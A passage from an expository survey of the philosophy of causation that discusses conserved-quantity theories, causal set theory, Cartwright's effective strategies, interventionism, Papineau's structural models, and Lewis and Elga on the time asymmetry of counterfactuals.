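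Relativity raises a different difficulty. Observers in relative motion disagree about which distant events happen at the same time, so they divide the history of the universe into different sequences of states. If each state of the universe produces later ones, one way of dividing spacetime into moments must be correct. Maudlin is willing to accept this because he thinks a preferred division is the most natural way to explain certain quantum experiments. Sebens shows that classical electromagnetism does not need one. He rewrites its laws so that, at each point of spacetime, they take input from the point's past light cone and determine changes into its future light cone, the region that signals from the point could reach. Production is then local, so it does not depend on how any observer divides spacetime.

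Some philosophers agree that laws govern the world but deny that earlier events produce later ones. *Governing Without A Fundamental Direction of Time* (Chen and Goldstein, 2021) proposes that laws govern by limiting which complete histories of the universe are possible. If someone throws a stone straight up, Newton's laws allow a history in which it rises and falls back and exclude one in which it hovers at the top. On this view, the laws apply to the whole path at once, and neither the throw nor the landing produces the other.

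Chen and Goldstein argue mainly that physicists take seriously many candidate laws that don't describe step-by-step change. Einstein's equation for general relativity, in its usual form, relates the geometry of spacetime to the matter in it. The Past Hypothesis is about a single time. If production is the only way for laws to govern, the Past Hypothesis may be true but can't be a law. Chen and Goldstein prefer to let physicists find out what form the laws take. They doubt that causation is fundamental, but their account is compatible with fundamental causes as long as laws can govern without them.

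Adlam's *Laws of Nature as Constraints* (2021) describes how to rewrite ordinary step-by-step laws so that they also fit this account. A deterministic law becomes the requirement, with probability 1, that the actual history be one of those the law allows. The rewritten law makes the same predictions as the original, so the success of Newton's or Maxwell's equations cannot be evidence for production.

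Maudlin has to rely on other evidence. People explain a crater by the impact of a meteorite, but not the impact by the crater, and his view that earlier states produce later ones accounts for this directly. He also argues that production explains why the initial conditions of physical processes look random and their final conditions do not. His opponents want to derive these asymmetries instead. According to *Laws of Physics*, entropy rises steadily in almost all the histories that the right laws allow, a direction of time emerges from this rise, and production may also be derivative. If that derivation works, the laws already explain whatever a fundamental direction of time would explain.

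### Handing on energy and momentum

Wesley Salmon and Phil Dowe looked for causation in quantities that physicists can measure. They are fundamentalists only loosely, because they define causation in terms of something else. But they place it in basic physics and treat it as independent of any observer.

Their starting point was a puzzle about a rotating spotlight in the middle of a round building. A pulse of light travelling from the lamp to the wall is a causal process. The bright spot that sweeps around the wall is not, although it looks like a moving object. In a large enough building, the spot could move faster than light without violating relativity, because nothing travels with it. In 1984 Salmon proposed that a causal process can transmit a *mark*. A red filter near the lamp turns the pulse red all the way to the wall, but a filter held against the wall reddens the spot only where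 the filter is.

Cartwright found a counterexample. Suppose that just before the spot reaches the filter at the wall, someone puts a red lens on the lamp. The spot turns red at the filter and stays red, as if it had transmitted the mark. Salmon had to require that the spot would have stayed white if nobody had marked it at the wall. This made his theory depend on claims about what would have happened otherwise, which he had wanted to avoid.

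Dowe suggested a simpler theory in *Wesley Salmon’s Process Theory of Causality and the Conserved Quantity Theory* (1992). A *conserved quantity* is one whose total never changes in a closed system, such as energy, momentum or electric charge. An object's *world line* is the path through spacetime that represents its history. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Processes* gives Dowe's two definitions, which amount to this:

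- A causal process is the world line of an object that possesses a conserved quantity.
- A causal interaction is an intersection of world lines at which the objects exchange a conserved quantity.

In *Causality without Counterfactuals*, Salmon (1994) accepted Dowe's definition of an interaction but changed the definition of a process. He defined a causal process as the world line of an object that transmits a nonzero amount of an invariant quantity, one that has the same value for all observers. An object transmits a quantity between two points if it has that quantity at every stage between them without exchanging any of it with something else. Salmon added this requirement because, when a spot of light moves across a wall, every lit patch along its path has energy but receives it from the lamp rather than from the previous patch. Dowe replied in *Causality and conserved quantities* (1995)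 that possessing the quantity is enough, because the patches of wall have the energy and the spot has none. Salmon later went back to conserved quantities but kept the requirement of transmission.

The collision between two billiard balls fits both versions. Suppose each ball has a mass of 0.2 kilograms, and ball A hits the stationary ball B at three metres per second. A transfers all its momentum, 0.6 kilogram-metres per second, to B. The balls' world lines meet and they exchange momentum, so the collision is a causal interaction. Each ball keeps its mass before and after the collision, so its world line is a causal process. When the shadows of two balls cross, there is no interaction because no momentum or energy passes between the shadows.

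Salmon also uses conserved quantities to distinguish causes from coincidences. In one example, a baseball and a nitrogen molecule hit a window at almost the same time, and the window shatters. The flying glass has far more momentum than the molecule had, but the baseball's momentum accounts for it. Salmon can therefore say that the ball broke the window without asking what would have happened if the ball had missed.

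The theory works less well for fields. A billiard ball has a world line, but an electromagnetic field fills a whole region. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites Marc Lange's argument that we can't treat field energy as a kind of stuff whose flow can be uniquely traced. Weaver raises a similar objection using gravitational waves. These are ripples in spacetime itself and so have no world lines within it, yet a strong enough wave could break a planet apart. General relativity also has no generally valid law of energy conservation. Kistler replies that the theory may still hold locally, where spacetime is nearly flat, and that we can replace an object's world line with a path along which a field carries energy. But "carry" is itself a causal word. To avoid circularity, he explains it by the physical laws of energy propagation, which makes the laws more basic than the transfer.

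The definitions also fail to pick out what is relevant to an effect. Suppose someone puts a chalk mark on the white ball, which then strikes the black ball and sinks it. Chalking the ball is a causal interaction, and an unbroken chain of processes and interactions leads from it to the black ball's fall, yet the chalk did not sink the black ball. Dowe added a condition that requires the facts themselves to be linked. Whenever the chain passes from one quantity to another, an interaction must change both under a single law. If a rolling steel ball picks up an electric charge on its way to a collision, this condition rules out the charge as a cause of the collision's outcome, because no interaction turns the charge into momentum. Applying the condition to the chalk would first require translating "has a chalk mark" into a statement about conserved quantities, and translating "smokes twenty cigarettes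 a day" would be much harder.

Absences raise a similar problem. A gardener who stays indoors can kill a plant by not watering it, though no energy passes from the gardener to the plant. Dowe calls this "quasi-causation" and explains it roughly by saying that watering would have prevented the death. This explanation relies again on claims about what would have happened otherwise. It also excludes many cases from causation proper, such as scurvy resulting from a lack of vitamin C. Jonathan Schaffer objects that people use quasi-causes in explanations and decisions just as they use causes, so Dowe's broader notion, which includes both, deserves the name "causation" more than his narrow one.

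The definitions also leave open which event is the cause, because they treat the incoming and outgoing sides of an interaction alike and so apply equally to the reversed collision. Even without reversing time, momentum doesn't determine which event is the cause. An observer who moves east alongside ball A at three metres per second sees A at rest. This observer sees B come from the east, hit A and stop, and A move off to the west. All observers agree that the balls exchanged momentum, but they disagree about which ball gave it to the other.

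Dowe instead takes the direction from Reichenbach's common causes. Low pressure screens off a barometer's needle from a storm, meaning that the two are no longer correlated once the pressure is taken into account. The three form a fork that starts from the low pressure and is open towards the future, because usually no single later event also screens off the needle from the storm. Dowe defines the direction of causation as the direction in which most such forks are open. This may be correct, but the definition relies on statistics about many events, not on anything that passes between the balls. At the basic level, conserved quantities can supply at most a connection without a direction.

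### The order of events in spacetime

A tremor on the Moon three seconds after a flash on Earth lies inside the flash's future light cone, so all observers will agree that the flash came first. If the tremor comes only half a second after the flash, it lies outside the cone, and observers moving fast enough in different directions will disagree about which event came first. Salmon stresses that whether two events could be causally connected is the same for every observer, unlike lengths, durations and momenta.

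This suggests that the relation "could influence" may be more basic than distance or duration. In 1977 the philosopher David Malament, building on a result by Stephen Hawking, A. R. King and P. J. McCarthy, proved a theorem that supports this idea. Suppose you know, for each pair of points in a spacetime, whether a signal could get from one to the other, but you have no coordinates, distances or clock readings. Provided that no two points have the same past or the same future, this information determines which points are close together, which paths are smooth, and where every light cone lies. That condition excludes, among others, spacetimes in which a traveller could return to their own past.

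The order of events determines the geometry of spacetime except for its scale, which may vary from place to place. Similarly, a Mercator map of the Earth shows angles correctly but makes Greenland look nearly as big as Africa, and nobody could work out the true areas from the angles alone.

In 1987 Luca Bombelli, Joohan Lee, David Meyer and Rafael Sorkin proposed a way to supply the missing scale. In their *causal set* theory, spacetime consists of separate elements with an order among them, and only finitely many elements lie between any two. The number of elements in a region gives its volume. A region of 10,000 basic units would contain about 10,000 elements, with random variations of around 100. Sorkin used such variations to estimate the size of the cosmological constant, which drives the accelerating expansion of the universe. He made the estimate before astronomers detected the acceleration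 in 1998, and it had roughly the right order of magnitude.

The main difficulty is that almost all large causal sets look nothing like spacetime. A typical one has just three layers, so it contains no long histories. The theory therefore needs a law that favours the rare sets that resemble our universe. David Rideout and Sorkin studied models in which a causal set grows one element at a time. In the simplest, a biased coin flip for each existing element determines whether the new element comes after it. The new element also comes after everything that precedes the elements selected this way. These models do not include quantum effects. In 2025, Weaver still classed causal set theory, along with string theory, among the "speculative and incomplete" theories of quantum gravity.

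In these results, "causal" order shows only which events could be connected, which Rovelli distinguishes from causation itself. An empty spacetime has a full set of light cones, and Malament's theorem applies to it, though nothing in it happens or causes anything. The order's direction also comes from outside the geometry, since Malament's theorem recovers the same geometry when "before" and "after" are exchanged for every pair of points. Some physicists ask whether quantum theory allows the order of events to be indefinite.

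The growing causal sets come closer to causation, because each new element comes into being after others, much as Maudlin imagines. Rideout and Sorkin also required that the probability of a new element's birth not depend on elements outside its past. But the direction of growth is an assumption of the model. The theorem and causal set theory support the claim that possible influence is a basic feature of spacetime, but not the further claim that causes are basic too.

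### Detecting a particle

Weaver defends fundamental causation with an argument from the laboratory instead. His target is the claim that fundamental physics contains no causation. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A physicist's knowledge that electrons exist rests partly on seeing the results of experiments.
2. Seeing requires a causal chain that leads from the thing under study to the observer's senses, so the electrons in these experiments must play a causal role.
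3. If electrons play a causal role, there is causation in fundamental physics.

One of his examples is the cloud chamber, a glass vessel full of vapour that is ready to condense. A charged particle passing through it knocks electrons off atoms, and droplets form around the resulting ions, so the invisible particle leaves a visible trail. A magnetic field bends the trails of positive and negative particles in opposite directions. In the late 1920s Dmitri Skobeltsyn noticed trails that looked like those of electrons but curved the opposite way, and Carl Anderson later identified such a particle as the positron, the electron's positively charged counterpart.

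The argument is strong against an eliminativist who trusts physics, because anyone who says science has shown there are no causes must explain how people learned the science. If the particle did not cause the trail, it is hard to see why the trail should count as evidence of a particle. Weaver says most philosophers of perception accept the causal premise. He cites Barry Loewer, who denies that causation is fundamental, as agreeing that perceptual beliefs depend causally on experience.

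Anderson's photograph also shows where the argument is weaker. A positron moving upwards leaves the same curved line as an electron moving downwards, so the curve alone did not show which he had found. But Anderson had put a lead plate across the chamber, and the trail bent more sharply above it than below. Because slower particles bend more, he concluded that the particle had come from below, lost energy in the lead, and was therefore positive. The basic laws also permit an electron to come from above and gain energy, if countless atoms in the lead happen to push it in the right way. Nobody takes this seriously, for the same reason that nobody expects cream to separate from coffee. Anderson could tell which end of the trail came first only because the particle had passed through a large, disorderly piece of matter. The droplets depend on a similar one-way process, and Weaver himself says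 that condensation follows the second law of thermodynamics.

A non-fundamentalist can accept that electrons cause trails but still deny that causation is a basic ingredient of the world. Similarly, a single molecule contributes to the temperature of a gas, though temperature is not a fundamental property. Weaver answers that reducing causation does not eliminate it. If there is causation among electrons to reduce, then fundamental physics contains causation. This is a fair reply to anyone who says that electrons cause nothing, but it does not show that causation cannot be reduced.

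Weaver rules out a reduction of causation because existing attempts have failed. He quotes L. A. Paul and Ned Hall, who favour reduction themselves but call the prospects of a simple and unified theory "dim". These failures are some evidence against a reduction. However, most of the attempts failed because they gave the wrong result in an unusual case, such as one in which a second cause would have acted if the first had failed. Similarly, nobody has an exact definition of "cat" in terms of particles, but few people conclude from this that cats are among the basic ingredients of nature.

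## The view that causation is real but not fundamental

Causation could be real in the way cats are, without being a basic ingredient of nature. People who hold this view usually accept Nancy Cartwright's reply to Russell, although she drew a stronger conclusion from it. *Causal Laws and Effective Strategies* (Cartwright 1979) starts from a letter she received from TIAA, a company that insured college teachers. TIAA told her that people with its life insurance live longer, on average, than customers of ordinary insurers, but that buying a policy would not make her live longer.

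Russell thought that the only laws are what Cartwright calls *laws of association*, which state how often or in what amounts things occur together. The link between the policy and a long life is an association of this kind. It exists because college teachers tend to be healthy and have healthy habits. But someone who wants a longer life needs to know whether buying the policy is an effective strategy, and it isn't. Cartwright takes this to be an objective fact. French engineers building a canal in Central America discovered that spraying oil on swamps checks the spread of malaria and that burying contaminated blankets does not, and this was true whatever they believed about the disease.

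### Smokers who exercise

Cartwright's example about smoking, exercise and heart disease shows why looking more closely at the correlations can fail to pick out the effective strategies. The figures here are invented.

| | Smokers | Smokers with heart disease | Non-smokers | Non-smokers with heart disease |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exercise | 800 | 80 (10%) | 200 | 10 (5%) |
| No exercise | 200 | 80 (40%) | 800 | 240 (30%) |
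| Total | 1,000 | 160 (16%) | 1,000 | 250 (25%) |

In a hypothetical population, smokers have less heart disease than non-smokers overall, but more among people who exercise and more among people who don't. Statisticians call such a reversal *Simpson's paradox*. It happens here because the smokers are more likely to exercise, and exercise protects the heart more than smoking harms it.

Whether smoking is a good strategy for avoiding heart disease depends on what produced the correlations in the table. Suppose people join sports clubs and then pick up smoking from the other members. Deciding to smoke then doesn't change how much someone exercises, so the separate rows for exercisers and non-exercisers show the effect of smoking. It raises the risk in both groups. Since half of the 2,000 people exercise, the average risk is 17.5% if nobody smokes and 25% if everybody does.

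Now suppose a clinic enrols most smokers in exercise classes, but few non-smokers. Someone who starts smoking will then probably start exercising too, so the totals are the right basis for advice. Smoking lowers the risk from 25% to 16%, although exercising without smoking would be better still. The table is the same in both cases, so nobody could work out from its numbers alone which advice to follow.

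Cartwright proposes that C causes E if and only if C makes E more likely in every group of cases that are alike in all the other causes of E:

P(E | C & K) > P(E | K)

Here K is a description of which other causes are present. It must leave out anything that C causes, which is why we should not separate exercisers from non-exercisers in the clinic example. The rule can't define causation, because nobody can apply it without already knowing some causes.

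Dividing people into too many groups can be as misleading as dividing them into too few. Berkeley's graduate school was once accused of discrimination because it rejected a larger share of women than of men. When Peter Bickel and two colleagues compared applicants within each of its 85 departments, the difference largely disappeared, because women tended to apply to departments that rejected more people. Cartwright remarks that nobody would have accepted this defence if grouping applicants by roller-skating ability had made the difference disappear. We accept the grouping by department because we already believe that applying to an oversubscribed department causes rejection, and we have no such belief about roller-skating.

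### How much the argument proves

Cartwright shows that planners need causal information that a table of correlations may not contain. This is a good reason to reject Russell's advice to drop the notion of cause, at least outside fundamental physics. But Cartwright also concludes that causal laws are objective and irreducible to laws of association. Her main evidence for irreducibility is that every attempted reduction had failed because the cause was correlated with some other causal factor. She thinks two worlds could have the same laws of association but different causal laws.

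The argument does not establish that conclusion by itself. Correlations with further variables might settle what the correlations among three variables leave open. Even if they didn't, causal facts might rest on correlations together with other non-causal facts, such as the laws of motion and the way processes start. The argument also does not refute perspectivalism, because Price can agree that buying the policy is an ineffective strategy and add that strategies are effective or ineffective only for agents.

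Cartwright (2009), in *How To Do Things With Causes*, still accepted her old conclusion but called the argument for it "no good". Knowing that A causes R lets us predict what will happen if we change A and leave R's other causes alone, but our actions seldom leave those other causes alone. For example, California reduced class sizes to improve children's reading. Because it did so across the whole state in a short time, there were not enough qualified teachers or classrooms, and reading scores did not improve as intended.

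Conversely, a correlation that isn't causal can sometimes support a strategy. When Cartwright's husband, the philosopher Stuart Hampshire, was considering a move from Oxford to Stanford, he told her that he would live longer if he bought TIAA insurance. Cartwright thinks he was right, because he would have got the policy by becoming a professor in California, away from the unhealthy air of the Thames Valley.

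These cases show that a causal law is neither necessary nor sufficient for a good plan, but they don't show that correlations can replace causal knowledge. Trusting the correlation in Hampshire's case requires knowing how he would come to own the policy and what else would change when he moved.

### Interventionism

Woodward's four-condition definition of an intervention belongs to a broader position called *interventionism*. On this view, "smoking causes heart disease" means that some intervention on smoking would change how much heart disease there is. The claim is not about powers, energy transfer or laws that produce the future.

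Weinberger, Williams and Woodward call such claims "thin" in *The Worldly Infrastructure of Causation*. Someone who says that aspirin relieves headaches makes no commitment about what aspirin is made of or how it acts on the body, so later discoveries about these things are unlikely to prove the claim wrong. By contrast, nineteenth-century theories of light made good predictions but assumed a mechanical ether that doesn't exist. Thin claims can still be wrong, however. Physicists experimenting with cathode rays could not have known to control for X-rays before Wilhelm Röntgen discovered them in 1895.

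Woodward does not try to define causation in non-causal terms. In *Responses* (2022), he endorses a slogan he credits to Cartwright, "no causes in, no causes out". The philosophers Katrina Elliott and Marc Lange had complained that he never explained what the direction of causation consists in. He answered that he saw no reason to assume this question is clear or has an illuminating answer.

Interventionism is therefore compatible with several views about what underlies causation. A fundamentalist could say that powers explain why interventions have the results they do, while a non-fundamentalist needs another explanation of why our world contains so many relationships that support interventions.

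### What the world has to be like

Weinberger and colleagues ask which features of the world allow causal reasoning to succeed. They call these features the "worldly infrastructure" of causation.

Many variables are independent of each other. Coin tosses, for example, are not correlated with the weather or share prices. If everything were correlated with everything else, nobody could carry out a randomised trial, because any method of assigning patients to groups would be correlated with their health.

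Interventions are also often possible. An experimenter can often pick patients for treatment by lottery without some hidden factor influencing both the lottery and their recovery. A system's surroundings can also fix a quantity from outside. The ideal gas law, PV = kT, relates the pressure, volume and temperature of a gas but doesn't make any of them the cause. If the gas is in a rigid box surrounded by a large bath at a steady temperature, the box fixes the volume and the bath fixes the temperature, so Weinberger and colleagues conclude that volume and temperature cause the pressure. If the box had a weighted piston instead of a rigid lid, the weight would fix the pressure and the volume would respond. The law is the same in both cases, so a law connecting two quantities is not enough to make one the cause of the other.

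The large-scale behaviour of many things also depends little on small-scale detail. A bulldozer moves in much the same way whatever its quarks are doing, so engineers can find out what its levers do without a theory of the strong nuclear force.

Weinberger and colleagues suggest physical reasons for some of this independence. Gravity and electrical forces weaken with distance, and most large objects have almost no net charge. The Earth's gravity is also far stronger than that of anything else nearby. When two gas molecules collide, their momenta become correlated, but collisions with other molecules soon make them effectively independent again.

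Coarse-graining also removes very weak correlations. The exact positions of the atoms in a coffee cup may be very slightly correlated, through gravity, with the position of the person at the desk, but the correlation disappears if one measures the atoms' positions to only about ten digits. For the same reason, a coroner investigating a death by arsenic can ignore the pebbles on the Moon, even though they lie in the death's backward light cone.

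Weinberger and colleagues compare causal reasoning with vision. Light usually comes from above, so a bump is usually bright at the top and dark at the bottom, and a hollow is the reverse. Human vision relies on this pattern to judge shapes from shading, and its judgements are generally reliable because the pattern generally holds. Weinberger and colleagues think that human vision developed as it did because of this pattern, and that causal reasoning similarly developed to exploit the infrastructure. We can infer the infrastructure partly from the success of causal reasoning, but we can also check much of it directly, as with the coin tosses.

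On this account, causal reasoning may not apply where the infrastructure is missing, even within physics. In general relativity, for example, a full description of the matter in a region depends partly on the region's geometry, so it is unclear what it would mean to change the matter alone and see how the geometry responds.

### From correlations to causes

David Papineau wants to explain what causation is, and not only why reasoning about it works. Papineau (2025), in *Causal inference and the metaphysics of causation*, begins with the methods that epidemiologists and social scientists use to infer causes without experiments. He calls two quantities *causally linked* if one causes the other, directly or indirectly, or if they have a common cause. The methods rest on two "bridge principles":

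- **Reichenbach's Principle:** If two quantities are correlated, they are causally linked. If other quantities do not screen off the correlation, some link bypasses those quantities.
- **The Faithfulness Condition:** If two quantities are not correlated, they are not causally linked. If other quantities screen off the correlation, every link passes through those quantities.

Suppose that anxiety and weight are each correlated with high blood pressure but not with each other. By Reichenbach's Principle, each has a causal link with blood pressure. By the Faithfulness Condition, anxiety and weight have no link with each other, so blood pressure can't cause both of them or lie between them in a chain. The remaining possibility is

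anxiety → blood pressure ← weight

This inference gives the arrows a direction without using information about time. But it assumes the study has not left out a common cause. If social class made people both anxious and prone to high blood pressure, the correlations could be the same even though anxiety had no effect on blood pressure.

Some sets of correlations leave the direction of causation open, as the table about smokers does. Papineau cites a proof that in every such case further possible correlations would settle it. For example, data on knee injuries might settle the question about the smokers. If people pick up smoking at sports clubs, those whose injuries keep them from exercising will smoke less. If people exercise because the clinic enrols smokers in classes, injuries will be correlated with exercise but not with smoking. The proof does not show that the world always contains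 a suitable variable.

### Correlations that mislead

Papineau now rejects the view that causation is nothing more than the patterns of correlation from which these principles infer it. His reason is that causes and correlations can each occur without the other. I. J. Good and Patrick Suppes proposed theories of this kind in the 1960s and 1970s, and Papineau once defended one.

The philosopher Elliott Sober pointed out that the water level in Venice and the price of bread in London have both risen steadily since 1800. Years with high water levels are therefore likely to have expensive bread. But neither causes the other, and they need not have a common cause.

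Selecting cases by a common effect can also create a correlation. Suppose that half of a population is anxious and half is overweight, that the two conditions are independent, and that anyone with either condition has high blood pressure. In 100 people, 25 will have both conditions, 25 will be anxious only, 25 will be overweight only and 25 will have neither. A researcher who studies only the 75 people with high blood pressure will find that half of the anxious people are overweight, compared with all of the others, so anxiety would seem to make people less likely to be overweight.

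A defender of the probabilistic theory can reply that these are the wrong kind of correlations, but must then explain what is wrong with them without mentioning causes. Papineau thinks this may be possible for bread prices and blood pressure, though he finds certain quantum correlations harder to judge.

He considers cases of cancellation more damaging, such as one Germund Hesslow described in 1976. Birth control pills can cause thrombosis, a dangerous kind of blood clot, but they also prevent pregnancy, which can cause it too. Suppose the pill directly adds one percentage point to the risk of a clot. If pregnancy adds five points to the risk, and the pill makes pregnancy 20 percentage points less likely, then preventing pregnancy removes one point. Clots will be just as common among women who take the pill as among those who don't, although the pill affects the risk in two ways.

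In this case, the bridge principles would imply that blood clots cause pregnancy, because pills and clots are each correlated with pregnancy but not with each other, the same pattern as with anxiety, weight and blood pressure. Researchers can usually ignore this possibility, since an exact cancellation would be a fluke. But such a case is clearly possible, and it wouldn't be if causation were simply a pattern of correlation.

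Interventionism has a similar problem, since giving the pill to women chosen at random would not change the number of clots either. Woodward replies that the pill is still a "contributing" cause, which roughly means that it would make a difference if a second intervention kept pregnancy fixed. Michael Strevens argues that this always leaves some unexamined assumption that other effects don't cancel out. Papineau sides with Strevens but leaves the dispute open.

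### Laws with independent disturbances

Papineau locates causation in the laws behind the correlations instead. He considers structural causal models whose equations are deterministic laws. We can put the quantities in an order, so that each depends only on earlier ones and on an independent disturbance of its own:

Xᵢ = F(X₁, …, Xᵢ₋₁, eᵢ)

The disturbances, or *exogenous terms*, include enough microscopic detail to make the laws deterministic. On this theory, X causes Y if and only if X is an ancestor of Y in such a structure. Most people who use these models take the direction of the arrows for granted, but Papineau thinks the independence of the disturbances explains it.

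A simple example shows how independence can give an equation a direction. Ann tosses a coin and puts a marble in a box if it lands heads. Ben does the same with his own coin. If X is the number of marbles Ann puts in, u is the number Ben puts in and Y is the total, then

Y = X + u

Ben's coin is independent of Ann's, so this equation has the required form, with Ann's marble as a cause of the total. The rearranged equation X = Y − u, which would make the total a cause of Ann's marble, lacks that form because u is not independent of Y. If the box holds two marbles, Ben must have put one in, and if it is empty, he can't have.

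Reichenbach's Principle now follows for any quantities such laws cover. Two quantities with no shared ancestry depend on separate sets of independent disturbances, so they can't be correlated. The Faithfulness Condition holds except where influences happen to cancel. The pill counts as a cause of clots because it is an ancestor of them by two routes.

The theory also explains why we can't learn what causes bread prices from the Venetian water level. The relevant laws connect each year's price and water level with their own values the year before, but no law connects the price with the water level in the same year. In the blood pressure example, selecting only patients with high blood pressure means that the disturbances affecting anxiety and weight are no longer independent.

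On this account causation is not fundamental, because it depends on laws and on the statistics of many small influences. Papineau (2022), in *The Statistical Nature of Causation*, accepts that the account rules out causation in a universe containing only two perfectly hard balls, because there would be no independent disturbances. One ball could strike the other and the other could move off, but the impact would not cause the motion. Papineau grants that we can imagine causation in such a universe but holds that it is impossible.

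A fundamentalist like Maudlin would see this as a refutation. But it is less strange given that the laws also allow the reversed collision. With nothing else in the universe, it is hard to say what would make one ball's arrival the cause rather than the effect.

### What makes a causal claim true

Papineau holds that "smoking causes cancer" is true because smoking is an ancestor of cancer in a structure of laws with independent disturbances. Weinberger and colleagues deny that the infrastructure they describe makes causal claims true, and they doubt that anyone can reduce causation to facts about statistical independence.

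Their comparison with vision seems to support a modest reading, on which the infrastructure only helps us find causes. Light from above helps us see that a ball is round, but the ball is still round in the dark. Likewise, causes might exist in a world without independent variables or interventions, though nobody could discover them there.

But Weinberger, Williams and Woodward also make a stronger claim that doesn't fit this comparison. They think that if the infrastructure is absent, it may not be true that C causes E even when a law connects them. *Why Does Causal Reasoning Work?* adds that our causal concepts are unsuited to judging what causes what in such a world. Woodward's comparison with personal identity fits better. Our ideas about who is the same person as whom developed in a world where minds don't split in two or move into new bodies. If minds did these things, there might be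 no right answer about who was who.

On this stronger reading, causal claims can be true or false only if the infrastructure exists. But the infrastructure does not fully explain what makes them true, because the same general features are present whether or not aspirin relieves headaches. Papineau's theory tries to supply the rest of the explanation with the particular laws that connect aspirin with headaches.

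### Is independence already a causal notion?

Papineau defines an exogenous term as one that appears only on the right-hand side of the equations, and he defines independence in terms of probabilities. Neither definition mentions causation, so the wording of his theory is not circular, as it would be if "exogenous" meant "not caused by anything else in the system". Papineau (1988) had already claimed that the independence of background factors gives a non-circular account of causal direction.

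Some structures satisfy the definition but reverse cause and effect. For example, one can write a rule that gives Ann's contribution from the total number of marbles. If the box is empty, she put in none, and if it holds two, she put in one. If it holds one, a new coin toss decides whether the marble was hers. This rule reproduces all the frequencies, and the new toss is independent of the total. Under the definition as it stands, the total would therefore be a cause of Ann's contribution.

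Papineau accepts that such structures exist but considers them artificial. Some are not genuinely lawlike, some break down when one adds further quantities, and others fail to distinguish large-scale from microscopic quantities. The rule for the marbles is easy to dismiss, because no third coin was involved when Ann and Ben filled the box. But this means that independence alone doesn't determine the direction. The theory also needs a non-causal way to tell genuine laws and quantities from invented ones. It would be circular if it defined a genuine law as one that describes how the total comes about. Papineau leaves a full treatment of such cases to his book *Causation* (2026).

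The two accounts also differ over how much correlations can establish. Woodward insists that every inference from statistics to causes uses some causal assumption, such as the assumption that no common cause has been left out. Papineau replies that further correlations could replace that assumption. This reply works only if those correlations actually exist. Papineau thinks they do, because random quantum events can always disturb an outcome and so give every effect at least one independent source of variation. If he is right, his reduction depends on a fact about physics that could have been otherwise.

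Papineau traces the independence of the disturbances to quantum events in the 2022 paper and compares it with the assumptions behind thermodynamics in the 2025 one, so Weinberger and colleagues are not quite accurate when they write that he suggests no physical basis for it. But he admits there is more to say about why the independent influences always come before their joint effects.

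## Does the low-entropy past give causation its direction?

Papineau traces causation to independent disturbances but leaves unclear why these come before their joint effects. The laws of motion can't explain this, because they link earlier and later states in both directions. Anyone who thinks causation is real but not fundamental therefore has to explain how a one-way relation arises from such laws. The rise of entropy is the obvious candidate, since it is one of the few things in physics that has a direction.

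In *The Time-Asymmetry of Causation*, Price and Weslake add the practical requirement that an account of causal direction should help to explain why it makes no sense to try to influence the past. If a lottery was drawn yesterday and you haven't heard the result, it would be absurd to do something now to make your number more likely to have come up. Saying that causes come first by definition doesn't explain why.

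### Lewis's small miracles

On the philosopher David Lewis's counterfactual view of causation, roughly, the effect would not have happened without the cause. This view gives causation a direction only if later events depend on earlier ones in this way and not the other way around.

Lewis (1979), in *Counterfactual Dependence and Time's Arrow*, tried to explain why earlier events don't depend on later ones. He admitted that people sometimes reason backwards. For example, Jim and Jack quarrelled yesterday, and Jim is too proud to ask a favour after a quarrel. Someone might conclude that if Jim asked Jack for help today, there would have to have been no quarrel. But Lewis thought that such reasoning belongs to special contexts, and that we normally hold the past fixed. He refused to make this a rule because it would exclude time travel and backward causation without considering the evidence.

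Lewis judged claims about what would have happened by comparing possible worlds, meaning complete ways that things could have gone. His example was "If Nixon had pressed the button, there would have been a nuclear holocaust". This is true if, among the worlds where Nixon presses the button, those most like ours contain a holocaust. Lewis assumed deterministic laws, so a world that matches ours up to some moment and then departs from it must break our laws somewhere. He called such a breach a miracle. A few extra neurons firing in Nixon's brain would be enough to make him press the button. Preventing the war and making everything afterwards match our world exactly would take a far bigger miracle. That miracle would have to remove Nixon's fingerprint from the button, the click from the tape, the warmth from the wire, his memory of pressing the button, and the light carrying his image out of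 the window.

Lewis's standard of likeness gives first priority to avoiding big miracles, second to exact match over a large region, and third to avoiding small miracles. By this standard, the closest worlds share our past until just before Nixon acts and then have a different future. The standard makes no reference to past or future. Lewis thought the asymmetry came from the way events in our world leave many traces. Given the laws, many separate sets of these traces are each enough to guarantee that the event happened, while few separate sets of earlier conditions guarantee that it will happen. He ended the paper by regretting that he couldn't connect this with entropy.

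### Gretta's egg

Elga, in *Statistical Mechanics and the Asymmetry of Counterfactual Dependence*, showed that small miracles work equally well backwards in time. At 8:00 Gretta cracks an egg into a hot pan, and by 8:05 it has cooked. In reverse, vibrations in the pan and sound waves in the air converge on the egg, which uncooks, gathers itself together and jumps up into its shell. Only a tiny proportion of the microstates that look like a cooked egg in a pan would lead to this. They are scattered so thinly among the others that some slight shift of a few molecules in the pan is enough to produce a microstate that doesn't. The disturbance then spreads from molecule to molecule, the waves never converge, and the egg stays in the pan.

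If we shift those few molecules in the real state of the world at 8:05 and use the laws to work out what came before, we get a history in which Gretta never cracked the egg, although everything after 8:05 is exactly as in our world. The egg formed in the pan long ago as a puddle of slime and gradually un-rotted. Gretta's memory and a neighbour's videotape of her cracking it came about through similar coincidences. Because this history contains only one small miracle and matches our entire future, Lewis has no reason to count it as less like our world than one in which she put the egg back in the fridge.

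Lewis wrongly thought that traces and laws together guarantee the event. With deterministic laws, only the complete state of a very large region guarantees it, as Field's argument about light cones also implies. Traces are good evidence only if something makes un-rotting eggs extremely unlikely. The history of the un-rotting egg starts in a state of high entropy, so an assumption about the early universe could rule it out.

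### Three assumptions about the universe

The philosophers David Albert and Barry Loewer make that assumption part of a general theory, which they call the "Mentaculus", after the Coen brothers' film *A Serious Man*. As stated by Loewer, in *Counterfactuals and the second law*, it has three parts:

1. **The dynamical laws**, such as Newton's, which say how the exact state of the universe changes.
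2. **The Past Hypothesis**, which says that at or soon after the Big Bang the universe was in a particular macrostate, one that had very low entropy and was much the same everywhere.
3. **A probability postulate**, which spreads probability evenly over all the microstates that would realise that initial macrostate.

The 100 droplets of cream show what the Past Hypothesis adds. Suppose that at each step one droplet, picked at random, moves to the other half of the cup, and that 75 droplets are now in the upper half. The chance that 74 will be there after the next step is three in four, so the cream will probably become more mixed. But the rule works the same way in reverse. If we know nothing else about the cup's history, the chance that there were 74 one step ago is also three in four, so the cream was probably more mixed then than it is now. If we also know that all 100 droplets were in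 the upper half 35 steps ago, the chance that there were 76 one step ago becomes about three in four, so the cream was probably less mixed then, as we would expect.

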